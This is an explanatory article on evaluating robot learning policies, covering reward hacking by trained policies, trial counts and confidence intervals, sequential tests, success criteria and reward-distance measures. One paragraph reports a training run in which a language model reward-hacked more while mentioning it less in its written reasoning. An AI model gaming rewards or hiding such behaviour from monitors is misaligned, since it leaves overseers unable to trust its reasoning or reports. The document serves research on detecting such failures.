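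These correlations describe how well a world model tracks real success for a particular set of policies. They can't be relied on for a policy trained inside the model, because training would reward any action that makes the model generate a success, including a failed grasp that the model shows as successful. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a theoretical reason to expect this problem. A team that trains a policy in a world model therefore needs a separate test of that policy.

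## Why can a fall in success go unseen, and how many trials would reveal it?

A team can miss a fall in success because none of the metrics it tracks shows the fall, or because it runs too few trials to tell a fall from bad luck. Trial counts in robotics are often small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which tested a real robot. The survey found no trial count for 19 of those 89. Among papers that gave a count per task or condition, the most common was ten.

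### How a fall stays hidden

A team that plots only the return can miss a fall because growing credit for partial progress outweighs it, as with the hovering arm.

Other summary figures can mislead in a similar way when they leave out failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system for testing simulated factory robots, warns that reporting completion times only for finished jobs can favour policies that finish the easier ones. Suppose a policy completes 90 easy jobs in 20 seconds each and 60 hard jobs in 60 seconds each, for an average of 36 seconds. A later policy completes the same easy jobs but only 10 of the hard ones. Its average is 24 seconds, so it looks faster although it completes 50 fewer jobs.

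Keeping only the checkpoint with the highest proxy score can remove the evidence of a fall in success. If success peaked halfway through training while the proxy score kept rising, the team will later test a worse policy on the robot and have no better checkpoint to compare it with.

Choosing a policy by its measured success avoids this, but the winner's measured success is then partly due to luck, as with the best of 100 checkpoints. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses one set of starting positions to decide which policy to keep, and runs a separate 200-episode audit that never influences the decision.

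Some teams measure success with the same reward model they train on, so every failed attempt that the model scores as a success raises both the reward and the reported success rate. Suppose the model also scores every real success as a success. An early policy succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the model wrongly passes 5 of its failures, so the team records 65 successes. A later policy succeeds in only 45 of 100, but the model wrongly passes 40 of its failures, so the team records 85.

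Abuelsamen argues that a quantity a policy optimises can't also be used to judge the policy. For example, PhysHOI learns to handle objects by imitating recorded human motion, but its imitation reward was highest when the simulated body never touched the object, because contact disturbed the motion. Even a success test that reads the simulator directly can be misleading. D-Grasp, a paper on learning grasps in simulation, notes that deep overlap between the hand and the object could raise the success rate, because the object got caught inside the hand and couldn't fall.

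A measure can also improve because the behaviour continues in a form it doesn't detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

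A proxy that passes a check early in training may fail later, and no one will notice if the check isn't repeated. Suppose a team watches 200 attempts by an early policy and finds none in which a failed task earns a high score. If such attempts occur once in 1,000, the team had an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. At 95 per cent confidence, finding none in 200 attempts rules out only rates above about 1.5 per cent. Further training can then make the rare behaviour common. The change can be sudden, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic task, so earlier results may give no warning.

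### An average that covers a subgroup

Even an accurate success rate can rise while the policy gets much worse at part of the task. Suppose a robot sorts parts, 80 per cent of them plastic and 20 per cent metal.

| | Share of trials | Old policy | New policy | Change in successes per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic parts | 80% | 50% | 70% | +160 |
| Metal parts | 20% | 90% | 40% | −100 |
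| All parts | 100% | 58% | 64% | +60 |

The overall rate rises by 6 points although the robot now fails with most metal parts. In general, if a subgroup makes up a share w of the trials and its success falls by D points, the average still rises whenever success on the other trials improves by more than

wD / (1 − w)

Metal parts made up 20 per cent of the total, and success with them fell by 50 points. A gain of 0.2 × 50 / 0.8 = 12.5 points with plastic parts would have offset that fall, and the actual gain was 20. A fall is easier to miss in a smaller subgroup. If only 5 per cent of the parts were metal, success with them could drop from 90 per cent to zero, and a gain of 5 points on the rest would more than make up for it.

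Whether success rises or falls also depends on the mix of trials. In a factory where half the parts are metal, the old policy would succeed 70 per cent of the time and the new one 55 per cent. A team that tested mostly plastic parts would therefore send this factory the worse policy.

Researchers often pool results across tasks. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which studies memory in robot policies, pools successes from all the tasks in a benchmark to estimate one overall rate. It notes that pooling treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable. With enough trials the estimate is precise, but it doesn't show how well a policy did on any single task. One kind of failure can also become more common while overall success rises, as happened with Luo and colleagues' robots, which opened the wrong drawer more often.

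### What ten or twenty trials can show

A measured success rate is an estimate of the policy's true rate. If p̂ is the measured rate in n independent trials, the Wilson interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n]

where z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

{p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)]} / (1 + z²/n)

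A simpler formula, p̂ ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], has zero width when every trial succeeds, which would imply that ten successes prove a policy perfect. The Wilson intervals for ten trials are more cautious:

| Successes in 10 trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 0 | 0% to 28% |

A policy that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could have a true success rate of 75 per cent. Abuelsamen calculates that narrowing the uncertainty in a policy's success rate to 10 percentage points either side takes about 100 trials in the worst case. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies on real robots, gives a figure of about 380 trials for 5 points either side.

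Comparing two policies is harder because chance affects both results. Suppose an old policy has a true success rate of 80 per cent and a new one 70 per cent, and each makes 20 trials. To find how often the new policy does at least as well, one adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of results in which it has as many successes as the old one or more:

P(new ≥ old) = Σₖ P(old succeeds k times) × P(new succeeds at least k times)

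The new policy wins in about 18 per cent of such comparisons and ties in about 11 per cent, so the team would see no fall in about 29 per cent of them. With 100 trials of each policy, the team would still see no fall about 6 per cent of the time.

Spreading many trials over many tasks makes the overall average steadier, but it can still vary by several points. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) tested one robot agent 50 times on each of 54 task variants, then drew six runs per variant at random, 324 in all, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The average score was 34.59, and the middle 95 per cent of scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. The agent never changed, so a difference of 3 or 4 points between two evaluations of this size could easily be chance. Six runs of a single variant are far too few to show whether the agent has got worse at it.

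### How many trials a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of the old and new policies, d = p₁ − p₂ the fall, and p̄ the average of the two rates. Each policy makes n independent trials. If both policies had the same true rate p̄, the difference between their measured rates would have a standard error of

√[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n]

At the 5 per cent significance level, a measured gap is statistically significant only if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error, in either direction. When the policies are equally good, about one test in 20 will still give a false positive.

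When success has really fallen, the measured gap varies around d, with a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n}

The test's power is the probability that it detects the fall. For a power of 80 per cent, d has to exceed the threshold by 0.84 of this second standard error. Setting d equal to the sum of the two amounts and solving for n gives

n = {1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]}² / d²

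For a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, this is (1.200 + 0.512)² / 0.1² = 293.1, so the team needs 294 trials of each policy. At one minute per trial, testing both takes almost ten hours.

| True success rate, old → new | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 80% → 75% | 1,094 |
| 80% → 70% | 294 |
| 80% → 60% | 82 |
| 80% → 50% | 39 |
| 70% → 60% | 356 |
| 95% → 90% | 435 |
| 99% → 95% | 285 |

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), also gives about 356 trials for telling a 60 per cent success rate from 70 per cent. Because n depends on 1/d², halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. A team that only wants to detect falls can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the 294 trials to 231.

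A small fall from a high success rate can matter a great deal when a robot must complete many jobs in a row. *HolidayFactory 1.0* calculates that a policy with a 99 per cent success rate per job completes 20 consecutive jobs 82 per cent of the time, assuming independent outcomes. At 95 per cent per job, it does so only 36 per cent of the time. A team that tested 50 jobs per policy would probably miss the fall from 99 to 95 per cent.

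Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. If two policies each succeed in 16 of 20 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about 25 points worse to 25 points better. Before releasing a new policy, a team may want to show that success has not fallen by more than some margin. Suppose both policies really succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the test uses a one-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Ruling out a fall of more than 10 points then takes about 200 trials per policy, and ruling out a fall of more than 5 points takes about 790.

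Large falls in a subgroup take far fewer trials to detect. In the sorting example, the formula gives 14 metal parts per policy to detect the fall from 90 to 40 per cent, though it is only approximate for such small numbers. Detecting the overall rise from 58 to 64 per cent would take 1,037 trials per policy. A team could therefore detect the fall long before the overall rise, but only if it recorded which parts were metal.

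Looking at many subgroups increases the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, testing 20 independent subgroups at the 5 per cent level will still produce at least one significant result 64 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25 per cent. Detecting the fall in success on metal parts would then take about 26 trials per policy in that subgroup instead of 14.

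### Starting both policies from the same positions

Teams can often reduce the number of trials by giving both policies the same starting positions and comparing the results in pairs. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail give no information about which policy is better. Each remaining pair favours one policy, and McNemar's test checks whether the split between them is more uneven than chance would explain.

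If the policies disagree in a share q of the pairs, the number of pairs needed is

n = {1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)}² / d²

Abuelsamen assumes that the two policies disagree in 30 per cent of pairs and calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 pairs, compared with the 82 separate trials per policy in the table. Pairing reduces the number of trials only if the policies tend to fail from the same starting positions. If their outcomes are unrelated, they disagree more often and pairing has no advantage.

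*PhAIL* estimates that detecting a 5-point difference requires 600 to 1,500 pairs. By the formula, that range corresponds to disagreement in about 20 to 50 per cent of pairs. *PhAIL*'s own tests had about 35 trials for each combination of policy and object. The paper acknowledges that this is well below the number required, though it is still two to three times the usual number in the field.

### Why trials that share a setup count for less

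All these formulas assume the trials are independent. Suppose a team tests a policy in five setups, each with its own lighting and camera position, and runs ten trials in each. In a badly lit setup, most of the ten may fail for the same reason, so the later failures add little to what the team learned from the first few.

If any two outcomes in the same setup have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of m outcomes is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent ones. A total of n trials therefore gives as much information as

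n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. With n = 50, m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this is 50/3.7, or about 14. More trials in the same five setups hardly help, because however many the team runs, the result can't exceed 5/0.3, or about 17. Adding new setups would help much more.

Abuelsamen recommends testing 93 different objects to estimate the success rate on unfamiliar objects to within 10 percentage points, since repeated trials with one object mostly give information about that object. *HolidayFactory 1.0* treats a whole run, rather than a single job, as the unit of statistical analysis, because the robot does many jobs in a row without anyone resetting the scene, and a badly placed part can affect later jobs.

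Shared setups can also bias a comparison. If a team tests the old policy on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a difference in lighting may be mistaken for a difference between the policies. Running more trials on each day would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. Alternating the policies within each setup prevents this. If the operator doesn't know which policy is running, as in *PhAIL*, they also can't arrange the objects more carefully for one of them.

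### Stopping when there is enough evidence

A team that has planned 294 trials per policy may not need them all if the fall is large. But if it repeats an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level as results come in, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8 per cent with two equally spaced checks and about 19 per cent with ten. The same problem arises when a team adds trials and tests again after a planned test finds no significant difference.

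A sequential test lets the team check the results after every pair of trials while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for success-or-failure results. The team first sets the risk limit and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the number of successes for each policy determines whether the team continues or stops in favour of one of them. STEP calculates the stopping rules in advance so that the risks from all the possible stopping points add up to no more than the limit. If the policies are too close to separate, the test ends without a winner. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

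Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to graded results with a test called N-SCORE. It works with any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. To test for a fall, the team starts with a quantity X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_old − r_new)]

Here r_old and r_new are the two policies' scores. ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts and depends only on earlier results. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the team concludes that the score has fallen as soon as X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

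X works like the money of a gambler who bets that the new policy is worse. If the new policy is at least as good as the old one, r_old − r_new averages zero or less, so the bet doesn't make money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that X has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the team checks it.

Suppose the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ξ = 0.5. X grows by half whenever only the old policy succeeds, halves whenever only the new one succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. X reaches 17.1 after seven results in a row against the new policy and 25.6 after eight, at which point the test stops.

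The number of trials saved depends on how large the fall is compared with the one the team planned for. With the best constant ξ, X takes roughly 225 pairs to reach 20 if success has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, and 64 if it has fallen to 60 per cent. A fixed one-sided test designed to detect the smaller fall takes 231 trials per policy in both cases.

Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to existing results from five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots. The results for each task compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained on that task alone. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies, including the full allowance for tasks where a test reached no decision.

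| Test | Simulated trials | Real-robot trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, graded progress | 598 | 286 |

STEP saved 36 per cent of the simulated trials and 25 per cent of the real ones, and N-SCORE with graded progress saved 70 and 43 per cent. These percentages depend on the fixed numbers used for comparison, 200 simulated and 50 real trials per policy and task. Most of N-SCORE's additional saving came from the graded scores. When Snyder and colleagues used it on success or failure alone, it needed slightly more trials than STEP. Like the other calculations, both tests rely on independent trials.

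### When a progress score can replace success

A graded score distinguishes between failures. Snyder and colleagues note that a policy that completes 90 per cent of a task is clearly better than one that never moves, yet both have a success rate of zero. Their scores had six to eight possible values, with equal credit for each stage, and the evaluators wrote the scoring rules before the tests. In a simulated fruit-sorting task, N-SCORE used graded scores to distinguish the two policies after 18 trials each, while STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 77.

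A policy's average progress can rise while its success rate falls. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts and its failures score 0.2 on average, while a new policy succeeds in 40 per cent and its failures score 0.6 on average.

| | Success rate | Average score of failures | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| New policy | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 |

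With enough trials, N-SCORE would correctly show that the new policy makes more progress on average, even though the robot would complete the task less often. Average progress is a proxy for success, and here it fails in the same way as the hovering arm's reward.

In Snyder and colleagues' tests on real robots, comparing progress revealed a difference between the policies after 29 trials each at cutting an apple and 36 each at clearing litter. On success, STEP had reached no decision in either task after all 50 trials. These results are good evidence that the policies differ in progress, but they don't establish that they differ in success.

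In simulated household tasks, Yang and colleagues' best policy succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts at simple tasks, with an average score of 0.39. On complex tasks it succeeded in 13.5 per cent, but its average score was higher, at 0.44. Since every success scores 1, failures must have averaged about 0.13 on the simple tasks and 0.35 on the complex ones. Complex tasks have more stages, so a failed attempt can earn credit for several of them. This compares tasks rather than policies, but it shows that a higher average score can accompany a much lower success rate.

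Evaluators can measure progress instead of success when partial completion has value in itself. If a robot clears seven of eight plates, a person has only one left to clear, so the average share of plates cleared may be what the evaluator wants to know. Progress is also useful early in development, when every policy has a success rate of zero. In both cases, the progress score should not be part of the training reward, because the policy could then learn to collect partial credit.

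When only completion counts, as with a peg that must end up in its hole, progress is better used as an early warning. A significant fall in progress is a reason to stop training and investigate. A rise doesn't show that the policy is safe to release, because success may still have fallen. Since the same trials give both measures, a team can use progress to reject bad policies quickly and save the longer tests of success for the ones that remain.

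Limiting the credit for failure makes progress a safer substitute. If no failed attempt can score more than c and the true average progress is S, the success rate must be at least

(S − c) / (1 − c)

If a failure can score at most c = 0.2, an average of 0.76 means that the success rate is at least 70 per cent. With eight equally weighted stages, a failure can score up to 0.875, so the same average is possible without a single success. A low limit also makes failures harder to tell apart, so the team loses some of the reduction in trials that made the graded score attractive.

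## How should a success metric be chosen, and a reward checked before training?

Counting trials helps only if everyone who scores them means the same thing by success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, paused above the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two thought the robot had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded.

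### A criterion that a second person can apply

If the success criterion is "the robot poured the ice into the sink", evaluators could disagree about whether a trial succeeded when the robot tipped the cup over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a more detailed criterion, requiring the robot to pick up the cup, pour out every ice cube and return the cup to the table without tipping it over. They want the person who designed the behaviour to write the criterion and someone else to apply it, because someone who doesn't already know what the writer meant is more likely to notice a gap.

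A usable criterion also needs numerical thresholds. In a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, Abuelsamen found that 98 stated a success criterion and no two stated the same one. In one grasping paper, the hand must hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while in another it must hold the object for half a second in simulation, so a grasp that slips after five seconds would fail only the first test. A team should set such thresholds before training, because if it sets them after seeing the results, it can unintentionally choose the winner.

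The success metric should describe an observable outcome. In their survey of robot learning, Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot may carry out every washing motion and still leave the cup dirty, so the evaluator needs a separate test of cleanliness.

That test should not rely on the signal that produces the reward. If a reward model uses camera images to determine whether a peg is in its hole, the evaluator can measure the peg's depth with a gauge. The policy shouldn't influence the measurement either. Abuelsamen describes a system for turning objects in the hand. Its evaluators measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal and stopped, so the policy helped determine when its own error was measured.

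### Blind comparison and matched starting positions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend comparing policies by alternating between them within one session. Like PhAIL, they also recommend not telling the evaluator which policy is running. They keep the people who recorded the demonstrations away from the scoring, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. Neither source measures how much bias blinding removes, so the case for it rests on general experimental practice.

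The evidence for matching the starting positions is better. In a shirt-folding task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two policies five times from each of five starting positions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If each policy had started from a different mix of positions, the mix could have determined which one scored higher.

Testing from matched positions also showed that a change in the laboratory had affected the results. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed in all eight attempts from the same four, including four from positions where it had never failed before. A team that had retrained the policy in the meantime without rerunning the old one would probably have blamed the retraining.

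### Recording how the robot failed

Two policies with similar success rates may need different fixes. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a robot place an energy bar on a tray, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. The first failed to grasp the bar, or dropped it early, in six of its seven failures. The second picked up the bar all 20 times, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

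The evaluator can collect this information by answering a fixed list of yes-or-no questions during each trial. In a pancake task, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials. The answers showed that it flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to pick it up afterwards. A list covers only the failures someone expected, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend describing unexpected ones in words. For Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the list would need a separate question about whether the robot opened the wrong drawer.

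### Success is also a proxy

A success rate does not measure what the robot damaged, how long it took or what else it changed. The energy-bar criterion did not count collisions with other objects as failures. In another task, two attempts at pushing a bowl both succeeded, but one took 4 seconds and the other took 15 because the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. A policy could therefore raise its success rate while becoming slower or rougher.

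This objection is correct, and a longer criterion only reduces the problem. A practical response is to report several measures separately and set limits on those that must not get worse. Suppose one new policy succeeds in 88 per cent of attempts and damages 3 per cent of the parts, while another succeeds in 84 per cent and damages 1 per cent. Subtracting damage from success favours the first policy, by 85 to 83, but a 2 per cent limit on damage rules it out.

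The alternative is to combine everything into one score with the right weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life. If the prices are right, any trade between outcomes that raises the score is worthwhile, and a fixed limit could block it. Limits make more sense when nobody can justify the prices, which is common for damage and side effects.

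Separate measures can also reveal that one of them is misleading. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the software hands over control or a safety driver takes it. As Knox and colleagues point out, disengagements often prevent collisions. If safety drivers intervened less, the distance travelled per disengagement would rise, but collisions would become more frequent and the distance travelled per collision would fall.

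Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that damage occurs in no more than 2 per cent of trials takes about 150 trials without any damage. Such limits also can't protect anything that nobody thought to measure.

### Eight checks on a reward

After choosing the metric, the designer can compare the reward with it before training. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for this and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these closely. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the authors for missing details.

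| Check | What the designer looks for | If the reward fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Credit for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that it is harmless | Fault |
| Wrong order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | Fault |
| Wrong risk | A crash rate that people would reject but the reward makes worthwhile | Fault |
| Loophole | Bad behaviour, seen after training, that earns more than the same drive without it | Fault |
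| Missing outcome | Something people care about that has no term in the reward | Warning |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward made only to help the agent learn | Warning |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | Warning |

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), citing earlier work, still describes reward design for driving as neglected.

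### A crash, a parked car and a completed trip

Checking whether a reward ranks outcomes in the wrong order takes a few lines of arithmetic. Knox and colleagues imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a car that completes its trip. Almost anyone would rank the completed trip first and the crash last. The table gives the undiscounted returns under three published rewards.

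| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The town-driving reward gives one point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km trip with a crash halfway, so the car earns 500 points for progress. It gains 3 more for its speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The exact returns depend on assumptions such as trip length, but at any plausible length the progress would outweigh a penalty of about 2 points.

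Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

The intersection reward puts the three outcomes in the right order, but it still makes a high crash rate worthwhile. Let p be the share of trips that the car completes, with all the others ending in a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

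G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 0.835. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would therefore score higher than one that never set off. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one collision every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards broke even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

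The same equation gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of risk. To break even at one crash in 10,000 crossings, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 18,000 points instead of 10. With a penalty that large, an untrained agent, which crashes constantly, might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, though they didn't test either.

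The ranking check covers only the behaviours someone thinks to rank. It would have caught the flaw in the hovering arm's reward only if someone had compared a completed attempt with 100 steps of hovering just above the hole. When training later produces unexpected behaviour, the designer can edit the episode just enough to remove the fault, then compare the returns of the two versions.

### What happens when experts tune a reward

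Designers often skip such calculations, train an agent, and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth and colleagues used the food-and-water world to test whether a reward tuned with one learning algorithm also works with others.

In one study, researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions, using Q-learning with several discount factors and learning rates. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The values of τ were between 0.04 and 0.12. With 107 rewards written by experts and four different algorithms, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

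Chance accounts for some of this disagreement, since each average came from only ten agents. But large differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases with many more agents. One reward gave 0.1 points for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. At a discount factor of 0.8, agents avoided hunger on about 24 per cent of training steps, compared with 3 per cent at 0.99. With another reward, agents avoided hunger on about 14 per cent of steps when trained with the DDQN algorithm and under 2 per cent with A2C.

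A reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm, much as a model can be overfitted to its training data. If a team tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another, the comparison favours the first. If the team changes the discount factor, it also can't assume that the reward will still work.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts spend an hour each on the task, choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these experts, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy departed from the task. Many of these faults appeared only in harder layouts. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did when food and water were as far apart as possible.

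One expert's reward gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being neither. It was valid in the easier layouts. In the smaller of the two grids, the food can be three to nine steps from the water. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step completes a three-step walk without getting thirsty 73 per cent of the time, but a nine-step walk only 39 per cent of the time. At nine steps, the best policy under this reward was to stay by the water and collect 0.5 points per step.

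Most of the experts, 83 per cent, chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only about 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up over an episode. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This counts as overfitting under a lenient definition, which requires an advantage of only 2 per cent of steps with any one algorithm. Some losses were far larger. With DDQN, one expert's rejected reward scored 138,092, while the reward they submitted scored 1,031.

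Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can tune the training reward freely. Knox and colleagues would allow changes to the task reward only when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what they want.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Once a designer has written down two versions of a reward, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but leaves the ranking the same. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R are almost equal, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

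Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If the designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the terms in the expectation subtract it again, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

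D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, meaning that the distance between two different formulas can be zero (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

Gleave and colleagues proved that when EPIC is small enough, the best policy for one reward is also nearly the best for the other. The loss in return is at most

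16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K, which is at least 1, grows when the sample under-represents transitions that the two best policies make. The bound is loose. Suppose every true reward is either 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99. No two policies can then differ by more than 200 points, so the bound adds nothing unless D is below 0.125/K.

In practice, the result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in a simulated maze, where the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They drew transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of both, and also trained new policies on each reward. The true return is negative, so values closer to zero are better.

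| Reward used in training | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert policy | EPIC, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

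For the three learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good policy. Mirage, a reward designed to defeat the method, matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely reached that spot and the expert would gain nothing by going there, so Mirage looked almost perfect on both samples. The mixture exposed the flaw because it could get round the wall and then wander. A designer should therefore sample from competent policies with added random behaviour, although this will still miss a loophole that none of them reaches.

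EPIC doesn't use the rules of the environment, so it can detect differences between rewards that would matter only in a different environment. But it therefore also evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for these transitions because they lie outside its training data.

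*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of reward distances that do use the environment's rules. The method averages each reward over the next states that can follow an action, removes shaping and scale, and measures how far apart the results are. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically.

STARC also limits the damage that optimisation can do. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the proxy, d is the distance between them, and training moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as well on the proxy. Then

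J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d × (max J₁ − min J₁)

where J₁ is the true return and U is a constant. The worst possible loss is also at least a fixed multiple of d. The 2022 theorem on hackable pairs established only that almost any proxy can mislead, whereas this result measures how badly it can do so. Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC offers no guarantee of this form.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the true return lost was 0.856 for a standard version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous task with a simulated arm, however, sampling error inflated the distance estimates. A reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, while the exact opposite of the true reward had one of 1.71. The five rewards still ranked in the expected order, so a designer could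 use the estimates to rank candidates but not to confirm that one was close to the true reward.

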